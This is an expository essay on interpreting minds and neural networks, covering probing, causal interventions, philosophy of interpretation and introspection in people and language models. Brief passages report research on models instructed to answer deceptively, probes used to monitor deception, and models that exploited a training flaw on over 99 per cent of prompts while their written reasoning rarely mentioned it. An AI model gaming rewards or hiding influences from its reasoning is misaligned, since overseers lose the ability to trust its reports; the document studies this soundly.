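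In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a network uses a property by removing information about it from the network's activations. They trained a linear probe for the property, subtracted the part the probe was reading from every activation, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. Then they had the network, the language model BERT, continue its computation from the altered activations. Removing information about parts of speech made BERT much worse at predicting words, but removing information about where phrases begin and end hardly mattered, although probes could also read it. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network depended on the property.

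Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that an edit meant to remove a property may leave some of it behind or damage something else. A more specific test changes the property to a different value. Given "The key ___ on the table", a model should predict "is". If an edit changes the network's representation of the subject from singular to plural and the prediction becomes "are", while unrelated predictions stay the same, the model probably uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

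### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which a decodable property turned out to matter comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the changing colours of the discs across the whole board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 times. The model might have been tracking the board, or it might have learned a huge number of statistical patterns in the lists.

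Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the board's 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20 per cent of the time at best, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The probes with a hidden layer were wrong 26 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so training had made the board far easier to read. But the probes might have computed part of the board state themselves, and the network might not have used the board state it encoded to produce its output.

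So partway through a game they adjusted the activations until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, then let the remaining layers run. If the network used this information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It mostly did, making about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. The edits worked equally well when they produced boards that can't occur in a legal game. The network can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, because it had never seen them.

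Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained in 2023 that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. The labels were "black" and "white", but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, so a single direction can't represent "black" throughout a game. When they changed the labels to "mine" and "theirs", linear probes read the board almost perfectly, and adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the predicted moves much as the earlier edits had.

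This is strong evidence that later layers use an encoding of the board. It doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the board from a list of moves, and a probe can't show that either.

### Recent tests in language models

Language models have given more mixed results. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied when in training a readable property starts to affect a model's answers. The study tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on four kinds of task, using copies saved at eight points in training. It scored the probes by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In every model, the probes scored at least 0.99 from the earliest copy studied, saved at step 1,000 of 143,000. But the largest model's answers contained almost no information about the correct label at that stage (0.52) and improved to 0.91 only at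 the end of training.

Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, there was no clear difference. In four, all early in training, the push moved the answer the wrong way. It helped in just one, and that effect had gone by the next copy. (With 48 comparisons at this threshold, chance alone would give about two apparent effects.)

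These results support measuring readability and influence separately, but they do not support the conclusion that the models ignored the property. Xun made a simple change at one point in the network, and a different change might have had more effect. For the two largest models, the experiment's noise was also about twice as large as the largest effect it recorded anywhere.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started with a probe direction that does affect behaviour. Their probe uses the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B model to predict whether a statement is true, while the model follows an instruction to answer deceptively. Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer, "True" or "False", for 18.1 per cent of statements.

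They then asked which parts of the activation carried this effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case of 16,384 features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe's direction changed about 6 per cent of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for alignment with the probe and for estimated effect on the model's output changed 12 per cent. Removing the 16 that contributed most to the probe's reading, taking into account how active each feature was, changed 17.6 per cent. Removing random features changed less than 1 per cent.

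The paper's title therefore overstates its result. The probe had found something that the model used, but the weights alone did not reliably show which features mattered. Even the successful edits didn't make the model honest. Removing the 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so it mainly made the model less likely to answer "True".

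Sometimes a model's answers don't reflect information that a probe can easily read. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models the coordinates of shapes from engineering sketches and asked how two shapes were related, such as whether they were parallel or tangent. Linear probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73, on a scale where guessing among the eight answers scores 0.125. The models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. One model gave the same answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

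Correcting for such preferences closed only part of the gap. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised their scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether the models learned to report what they already encoded or learned something new.

The results also differ between models. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story a model was writing. The probes did best on Gemma, but in a pilot experiment, adding a probe's direction changed the mix of events as intended only in another model, OLMo.

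### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found that 16 of 8,064 voxels responded significantly to the photographs. The threshold allowed one false positive per thousand tests, so about eight would be expected even if every voxel contained only independent noise. After the team corrected for the number of voxels tested, none of the responses was significant.

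*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that network researchers need similar controls. Its equivalent of a dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A probe on such a network could still tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weakest findings of this kind, but not the larger ones. Random layers scramble the input but preserve some of its information, so a probe can often still read the answer.

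The paper proposes comparing a trained network with many randomised copies of itself. If $T$ is a probe's score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores of probes trained on $B$ randomised copies, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often randomness alone would do as well. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

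Using 100 randomised copies changed several conclusions. On the film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than its randomised versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than theirs. In the third test, a probe on a small Pythia model had to predict the locations of places from their names. The word vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the randomised ones, which had fallen to about 38 per cent, so it had learned something about geography beyond what the word vectors contained.

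Liang and colleagues ran the same control. Their probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 at detecting whether a whole sketch had too few or too many constraints, only slightly above the 0.68 to 0.69 for networks with random weights. Training added much more, about 0.2, for relations between pairs of shapes. Jung and colleagues compared their probes with predictors that saw only the text so far. The probes beat guessing for at least four events ahead, but beat the text-based predictors only for the next event.

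Comparing a trained network with a randomised one shows how much training has added to what a probe can read, but not whether the network uses the property. BERT may well use information about parts of speech that came straight from its word vectors, even in layers that fail the test. A layer can also pass because training created a pattern that no later part of the network uses. A claim that a network has learned to represent and use something therefore needs both this control and an intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also criticises causal methods, some of which find plausible explanations even in random networks.

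### When no causal claim is needed

Some uses of decoding depend only on whether the information is available. A speech model whose activations identify the speaker is a privacy risk whether or not the model uses that information. Shen and colleagues could identify the speaker from one widely used model's activations with 94.5 per cent accuracy. Engineers who build brain-controlled cursors and artificial limbs also need only a signal that reliably predicts the intended movement. Ritchie and colleagues note that these engineers pay little attention to whether their decoders resemble anything in the brain.

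Decoding can also help trace where information travels. In one experiment, people saw objects at the edge of their vision, and the experimenters decoded the objects' shapes from the part of V1 that handles the centre of vision. Direct input from the eyes couldn't explain this, so the experimenters took it as evidence that later areas send signals back to V1. Their conclusion doesn't require V1 to represent shape.

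In AI safety, the main use of this kind is monitoring. A probe that warns of deceptive or harmful answers is useful if its warnings are accurate, even if changing the activations along its direction would not affect the answers. Xun argues that the Pythia results support using probes to monitor a model much more strongly than using them to control it.

A probe has to work on cases unlike its training data, and a high score on familiar data doesn't guarantee that it will. Tiwari and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate probes were detecting the format of a task rather than the kind of reasoning they were supposed to detect. Anyone relying on such a probe needs to test it on examples where the format doesn't predict the kind of reasoning.

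## What is explained by attributing beliefs, desires and reasons?

When people ask why someone did something, they usually want to know her reason. A good predictor of her choices or a decoder trained on her brain activity doesn't provide one. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) applied this distinction to whole branches of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he thought the natural sciences mainly look for causal laws, while the human sciences, from history to psychology, mainly try to understand what human life and action mean. In an 1894 essay, he argued that psychologists should start from lived experience, in which thoughts, feelings and purposes are already connected. For example, a man worried about an unfinished manuscript doesn't have to infer that his worry is connected to the manuscript.

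The contrast was never absolute, since Dilthey allowed causal hypotheses in psychology as long as description came first. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus objected that the descriptions relied on hypotheses too. By 1900 Dilthey had decided that inner experience wasn't enough even for understanding oneself, and that people have to interpret their own words and actions from the outside, much as others do. Such interpretations can be wrong, so interpreters need some way to tell when they are.

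### Radical interpretation

In 1973 the American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker while knowing nothing about his language or beliefs. What a person says depends on what his words mean and what he believes. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining, he may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is sunny and be wrong. An interpreter would have to know either Kurt's meaning or his beliefs to work out the other.

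Davidson's solution was to hold belief roughly fixed while working out meaning. The interpreter notes which sentences Kurt accepts and in what circumstances. She assumes he is mostly right about what is in front of him, so if he accepts "Es regnet" when it rains and rejects it when it doesn't, she takes it to mean that it is raining. She uses words that recur in different sentences to interpret sentences she hasn't heard. She then uses these meanings to identify Kurt's beliefs, including false ones, and revises her account of both his meanings and his beliefs wherever it makes him look inexplicably foolish.

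Philosophers call her assumption the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence (the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent) and correspondence (he responds to the same features of the world that the interpreter would). Davidson thought interpreters had to be charitable. If a translation made nearly everything Kurt said false or contradictory, that would be a reason to reject the translation. But an interpreter who assumed from the start that Kurt was rational can't later claim to have discovered that he was.

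Davidson's interpreter must rely on behaviour alone. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with David Lewis's 1974 version, in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out what he believes, wants and means.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, thought that behaviour was enough to justify attributing beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its program, but it's usually easier to assume that it wants to win and work out which move would help. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

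The method's success doesn't by itself show that the beliefs are real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that they are, in the sense that any pattern is. He asks readers to imagine a picture of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, a shorter description is available, namely the bars plus a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. By a standard formula from information theory, if a fraction $p$ of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take about

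$$900\,[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)]$$

bits. That is about 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong the list takes all 900, and the pattern has gone.

His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Some arrangements of cells travel across the grid, and in principle someone could build a computer out of them and program it to play chess against itself. One estimate for a machine of this general kind is $10^{13}$ cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across. An observer could predict the computer's behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that it was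 playing chess could predict White's next move by working out the best one. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but she would do far less work.

Dennett thinks that people are like this too. We can predict that a man will duck if he sees a brick coming, but we couldn't do it by tracing the signals through his nerves. The prediction doesn't require a separate item in the brain for each belief, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it did. Attributing beliefs can also support causal claims. Dennett compares the effect of a "Free Lunch" sign outside a restaurant in New York with its effect in Tokyo. What the sign leads people to believe predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. In Pearl's terms, changing the sign's meaning is an intervention, and attributing beliefs predicts its result.

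Two interpretations of the same person may predict her behavior equally well overall and still disagree about particular cases. Davidson thought that such interpretations were like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett thought that they could conflict outright, even over whether she will decide to kill herself, and that no deeper fact determines which one describes her real beliefs. One wrong prediction wouldn't decide between them, since each interpreter expects some errors. This is a serious weakness if we interpret people to find out what produced a particular act.

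### Block's lookup table

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour cannot settle whether something is intelligent. He rejected the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say.

Block imagines programmers writing down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When a questioner types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply from the questioner, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass any one-hour test.

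The obvious objection is size. Suppose that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The machine must then store about

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$$

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Someone could redefine intelligence as responding sensibly without such an explosion of storage or search, but that definition refers to what happens inside the system, which is the point he wanted to establish.

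*Behaviorism and psychologism* considers a defence of the behavioural view, which holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, explains why it isn't intelligent. The machine runs out of replies after an hour and can't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that the programmers could write longer conversations, that people also stop replying when they die, and that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either.

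Dennett's account has its own difficulty here, because we could predict the machine's replies very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, so the pattern is real by the compression standard. An interpretivist can accept this and say that the beliefs belong to Bertha or the programmers, but would need to know how the machine works to say so.

A more modest reply is that behaviour is good evidence about internal processing, even if it doesn't define intelligence. Nobody could build Block's table, so a system that talks sensibly for long enough must be doing something else. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind Centaur, take up roughly $10^{12}$ bits, far too few to store $10^{1500}$ conversations. This rules out a complete table, but not a mixture of memorised text and shortcuts. Block notes that Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist using keywords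 and stock replies, was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

### Grünbaum on psychoanalysis

An interpretation can also be wrong about a person who undoubtedly has beliefs and desires. Freud's patient Ernst Lanzer, known as the Rat Man, was tormented by the thought that rats would bore into his father's body as a punishment. When Lanzer was three or four, his father had beaten him for biting someone. Freud inferred that the beating had left Lanzer with an unconscious hatred of his father, that this hatred produced a wish to see him punished by rats, and that Lanzer's mind had turned the unacceptable wish into a fear.

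The story connects the biting child with the biting rats, but Adolf Grünbaum (2012), in *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, argues that a shared theme, however striking, never shows by itself that one event caused the other. Suppose that a woman visits Frank Lloyd Wright's house Fallingwater, which she had never heard of, and dreams that night of a house just like it, for the first time in her life. The visit probably influenced the dream. Now suppose that a man who sees houses every day dreams of a house. He saw one the day before, but he also sees one before every night on which he dreams of something else. For $X$ to be causally relevant to $Y$ in a group $C$, Grünbaum requires that

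$$P(Y \mid X, C)\neq P(Y \mid \text{not } X, C)$$

Freud would have had to show that obsessions like Lanzer's are more common among people whose fathers beat them for biting than among otherwise similar people. Even that would only show an association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder, because something else might cause both the beatings and the obsessions.

A patient may sincerely accept an analyst's interpretation, and remember events that fit it, even though it is wrong. Grünbaum (1986), in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, argues that what patients say in treatment tends to reflect the analyst's own expectations. A patient's recovery doesn't show that the interpretation was right either. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* describes the classic charge that one can explain the successes of psychoanalysis without mentioning repression or insight, and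 Grünbaum thinks analysts still have to show that their treatment is more than a placebo.

Some philosophers, including Karl Jaspers and Paul Ricoeur, defended psychoanalysis by saying that it interprets meanings and that Freud was wrong to think of it as causal science. Grünbaum replies that this confuses two kinds of meaning. Three rings of a bell mean that a bus is full because somebody uses them to signal it, while spots mean measles because measles causes them. Freud thought that symptoms have meaning the way spots do. If his defenders give up the causal claim, they can no longer explain why the patient fell ill.

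Interpretivists can reject Jaspers's position. Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes, because a person can have a good reason for doing something and do it for a different one. On that view, making sense of an action identifies only a *possible* reason for it. Dennett adds that interpreters should reject an interpretation if they can defend it only by inventing ever stranger beliefs. His example is a woman who supposedly didn't think a gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. Neither argument justifies Freud's account of Lanzer, but both show how an interpretation could improve on it.

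### Language models as experimental subjects

Researchers now give language models the tests that psychologists designed for people, a practice some call machine psychology. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several classic decision problems, but that small changes to the wording could make its answers much worse.

The best-known tests concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In a typical one, a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into, and the model has to say what she thinks is in the bag. Michal Kosinski (2024) gave eleven models 40 such tasks. To pass a task, a model had to answer eight versions correctly, including controls in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-old children in earlier studies, while GPT-3.5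 passed 20 per cent. Tomer Ullman (2023) had made small changes to the stories given to GPT-3.5. When the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn, the model still said that she would expect chocolate. A system that had learned the usual ending might well make that mistake, which would be unlikely for a child who understood the original story.

Failures also need follow-up tests. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did poorly at recognising when a character in a story had given offence without meaning to, while the much weaker LLaMA 2 did better than people. They then varied how likely the character was to know the relevant fact. The results showed that LLaMA 2's success was illusory, possibly because it tended to say that people didn't know things, and that GPT-4 had worked out the likely answer but was reluctant to commit to it. These models are now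 several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it tests whether an interpretation suggested by one result can predict another.

All these experiments assume that there is a single subject to test. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) argue that it's better to think of a language model as playing characters. In their example, the game Twenty Questions, a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. If a model plays instead, and someone regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. Saying during the game that "it is thinking of a cat" would describe the character the model is playing, but the model need not have chosen an object.

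This view allows attributions of belief and makes them more specific. Suppose a developer instructs a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. If its weights encode what the cars are worth, it should quote lower prices when instructed to be honest and helpful. Shanahan and colleagues can then distinguish deception by the seller character from ignorance without saying that the model intends to deceive. The distinction between model and character matters less where a character stays the same across nearly every prompt. An interpreter in Dennett's tradition could then reasonably treat the character's beliefs and goals as the system's own.

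### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers proposes to do for AI systems what Lewis imagined doing for Karl. He wants researchers to determine a system's propositional attitudes, states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The long-term goal is a "thought log". For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. More ambitious logs would also show which attitudes led to which others, and by what mechanisms.

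A researcher would start with the computational facts about the network, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. She would then apply a theory of which facts amount to which attitudes. No complete theory exists, but most candidates use two principles. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and probes can test what information it carries. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, and testing that use requires interventions. Chalmers takes Othello-GPT as a case where the two kinds of evidence support each other.

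Existing methods cover only parts of this programme:

- Ordinary probes look for propositions that a researcher has chosen in advance, and training them requires knowing when each proposition is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) made them more flexible by finding names and countries separately and then detecting which belong together, so that a probe can report that Greg lives in Italy. This still works only for a limited range of statements.
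- Sparse autoencoders can find millions of features that nobody specified, but mostly concepts rather than propositions. The concepts *kill* and *humans* would be active whether a model was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".
- Most methods deal with something like belief. The proposition that a war has started means one thing as a belief and another as a goal, and researchers rarely have independent knowledge of a model's goals with which to train a probe.
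- Written reasoning comes in whole sentences and sometimes states goals, but it can misreport or omit what actually drove the answer, a problem it shares with other kinds of self-report.

Another obstacle is that, on many philosophical theories, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth, but on a planet where a different liquid looked identical, it would refer to that liquid, even if the speaker's internal states were the same. A log might therefore need facts from outside the network. Chalmers suggests including these facts where possible and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

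He answers critics who say that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs, by proposing "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. The proposal avoids the dispute about minds, but a thermostat's "goal" adds little to a description of its switch. Attributing such attitudes becomes useful only when it predicts something that a simpler description doesn't.

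### When an attribution takes a risk

A single action rarely says much about anyone's beliefs. Suppose that a man takes an umbrella whenever the expected cost of getting wet is greater than the cost of carrying it:

$$p\,w > c$$

Here $p$ is his credence that it will rain, $w$ is how much he minds getting wet and $c$ is how much he minds carrying the umbrella. Seeing him take the umbrella shows only that $p$ is greater than $c/w$. He may think rain fairly likely ($p=0.3$, $c/w=0.2$), or he may think it unlikely but hate getting wet ($p=0.05$, $c/w=0.01$). An observer who picks either explanation after the fact has only redescribed what he did.

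If he sees a forecast he trusts that gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, the first explanation predicts that he will now leave the umbrella at home, and the second predicts that he will still take it. This test could show the attribution to be wrong because the observer specified the man's desires beforehand and changed only his belief. Likewise, a refusal can't be the only evidence that a model judged a request harmful. In the reply inversion task, researchers tested this separately by asking the model about harm directly.

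Chalmers describes a case in which such a prediction failed. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to find a middle layer that was important when the language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can edit such a layer so that the model outputs "Rome" instead. The edited model also produces advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if the edit had changed a belief. But someone who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome should also be able to complete "Rome has a tower called", and the edited model doesn't complete it with "the Eiffel Tower".

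A defender of the belief attribution could say that the model believes the tower is in Rome only when the prompt mentions the tower first. That fits the results, and it might be the right description if it correctly predicts how other edited facts behave. But if each new failure needs another exception, the attribution will be no shorter than a list of the model's answers, and by Dennett's standard the model will have no such belief.

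## Can a system's own account of its thinking be trusted?

An observer who can't tell which belief led a man to take his umbrella can ask him. His answer helps only if it depends on what actually caused him to take it. Since at least 1931, psychologists have been testing whether people's explanations of their own behavior depend on its actual causes.

### People explaining their choices

In one experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Some had first seen him twirl a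 weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of these people said that the twirling had helped them and that the swinging cord hadn't.

In one experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

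In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and were later asked to name things, such as a detergent. Memorising a related pair doubled the frequency of the target answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said, for instance, that they liked the Tide box. Some of them may have been right, because if a tenth of students would have given the answer anyway, about half of those who gave it didn't need the pair. The explanations as a group left out a cause, but nobody can tell which students it affected, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular explanation was false.

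Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons don't look inward. They pick whatever seems a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. This predicts that people will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. (Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, which makes their failure rate a poor guide to everyday life. But their own guesses about what would influence people turned out to be no better than their subjects' reports.)

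In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch individual false explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Including switches that people said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Making the two faces less alike didn't improve detection.

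Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been the reason for the choice. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile although the woman in the photo they were shown wasn't smiling. Raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and switched choices. These qualities are therefore little help in judging whether an account is true, though listeners might well take them as signs that it is.

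### When people get it right

*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* repeated the face experiment, but an expert helped participants describe some of their choices. With that help, participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. How well people know their own choices therefore depends partly on how they are questioned.

The accuracy of self-reports also depends on the kind of choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine listed attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The team estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights for each person. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many people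 choosing homes had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

These are favourable conditions by Nisbett and Wilson's own account, since the possible causes were printed in front of the participants. But their theory implies that an onlooker should do about as well as the participant. Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy. The participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the onlookers' answers did for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants apparently had some information about their choices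 that the onlookers lacked. Matching onlookers to participants by age, background and other traits made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the participants' advantage came from private theories about people like themselves.

### Adding 36 and 59

A language model can also give a plausible account of a method it didn't use. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95 in a single step. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a network's features affect one another and the output, to trace how it does this. They found two parallel paths. One works with rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get one ending in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, the only one that ends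 in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This reply is good evidence that the model knows the method taught in schools, but poor evidence of how it produced 95, because neither path involves carrying a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects likewise seem to have given an explanation they had learned from their culture.

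The graph is evidence about the computation, although it too is a simplified reconstruction that could omit something. The features in the last-digit path are also active in quite different text, for instance where the model has to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. This is one reason to believe in the path, since a memorised answer to one sum wouldn't explain why the same features are active there.

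The model also gave its explanation after the answer, too late to affect it. If the model had written out the column addition first, the carried 1 would have been part of its input when it worked out the tens digit, and the model might actually have used it.

### Does written reasoning mention what mattered?

Developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects what the system computes. Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A when the hint is included, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

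In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The team also trained models in six settings with a flaw that let them score highly without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

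The rate depends heavily on the model and the hint. James Chua and Owain Evans, also in 2025, found that R1 acknowledged one kind of hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. The evaluation group METR then used hints too complicated to exploit without working something out, and the models' reasoning almost always showed them using the hint. A simple hint can change an answer without leaving any trace in the text, just as the stockings' position changed people's choices. A long calculation is more likely to appear in the text if the model needs to write out the steps to complete it.

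So if a model's written reasoning omits something, that is weak evidence that it had no influence, at least when the model could use it in a single step. The presence of a necessary calculation is much better evidence that the calculation influenced the answer. All these studies are from 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current models.

### Injected concepts

Experiments with hints test whether a model reports the influence of its input. To test whether it can report its internal state, researchers need to know what that state is, which is easiest if they create part of it themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) did this with Claude models. To get a vector for the concept *bread*, Lindsey recorded activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words.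 He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the bread vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about.

Naming an injected concept is weak evidence that a model noticed the injection, because adding a bread vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "bread" only because the vector made that word more likely. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model said that it noticed something *before* it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the models available to customers gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though this is compatible with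 a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness in reverse. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said that the word was an accident. If he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model's answer evidently depended on its earlier activations and not just on the transcript, so an experimenter could make the answer false by altering those activations.

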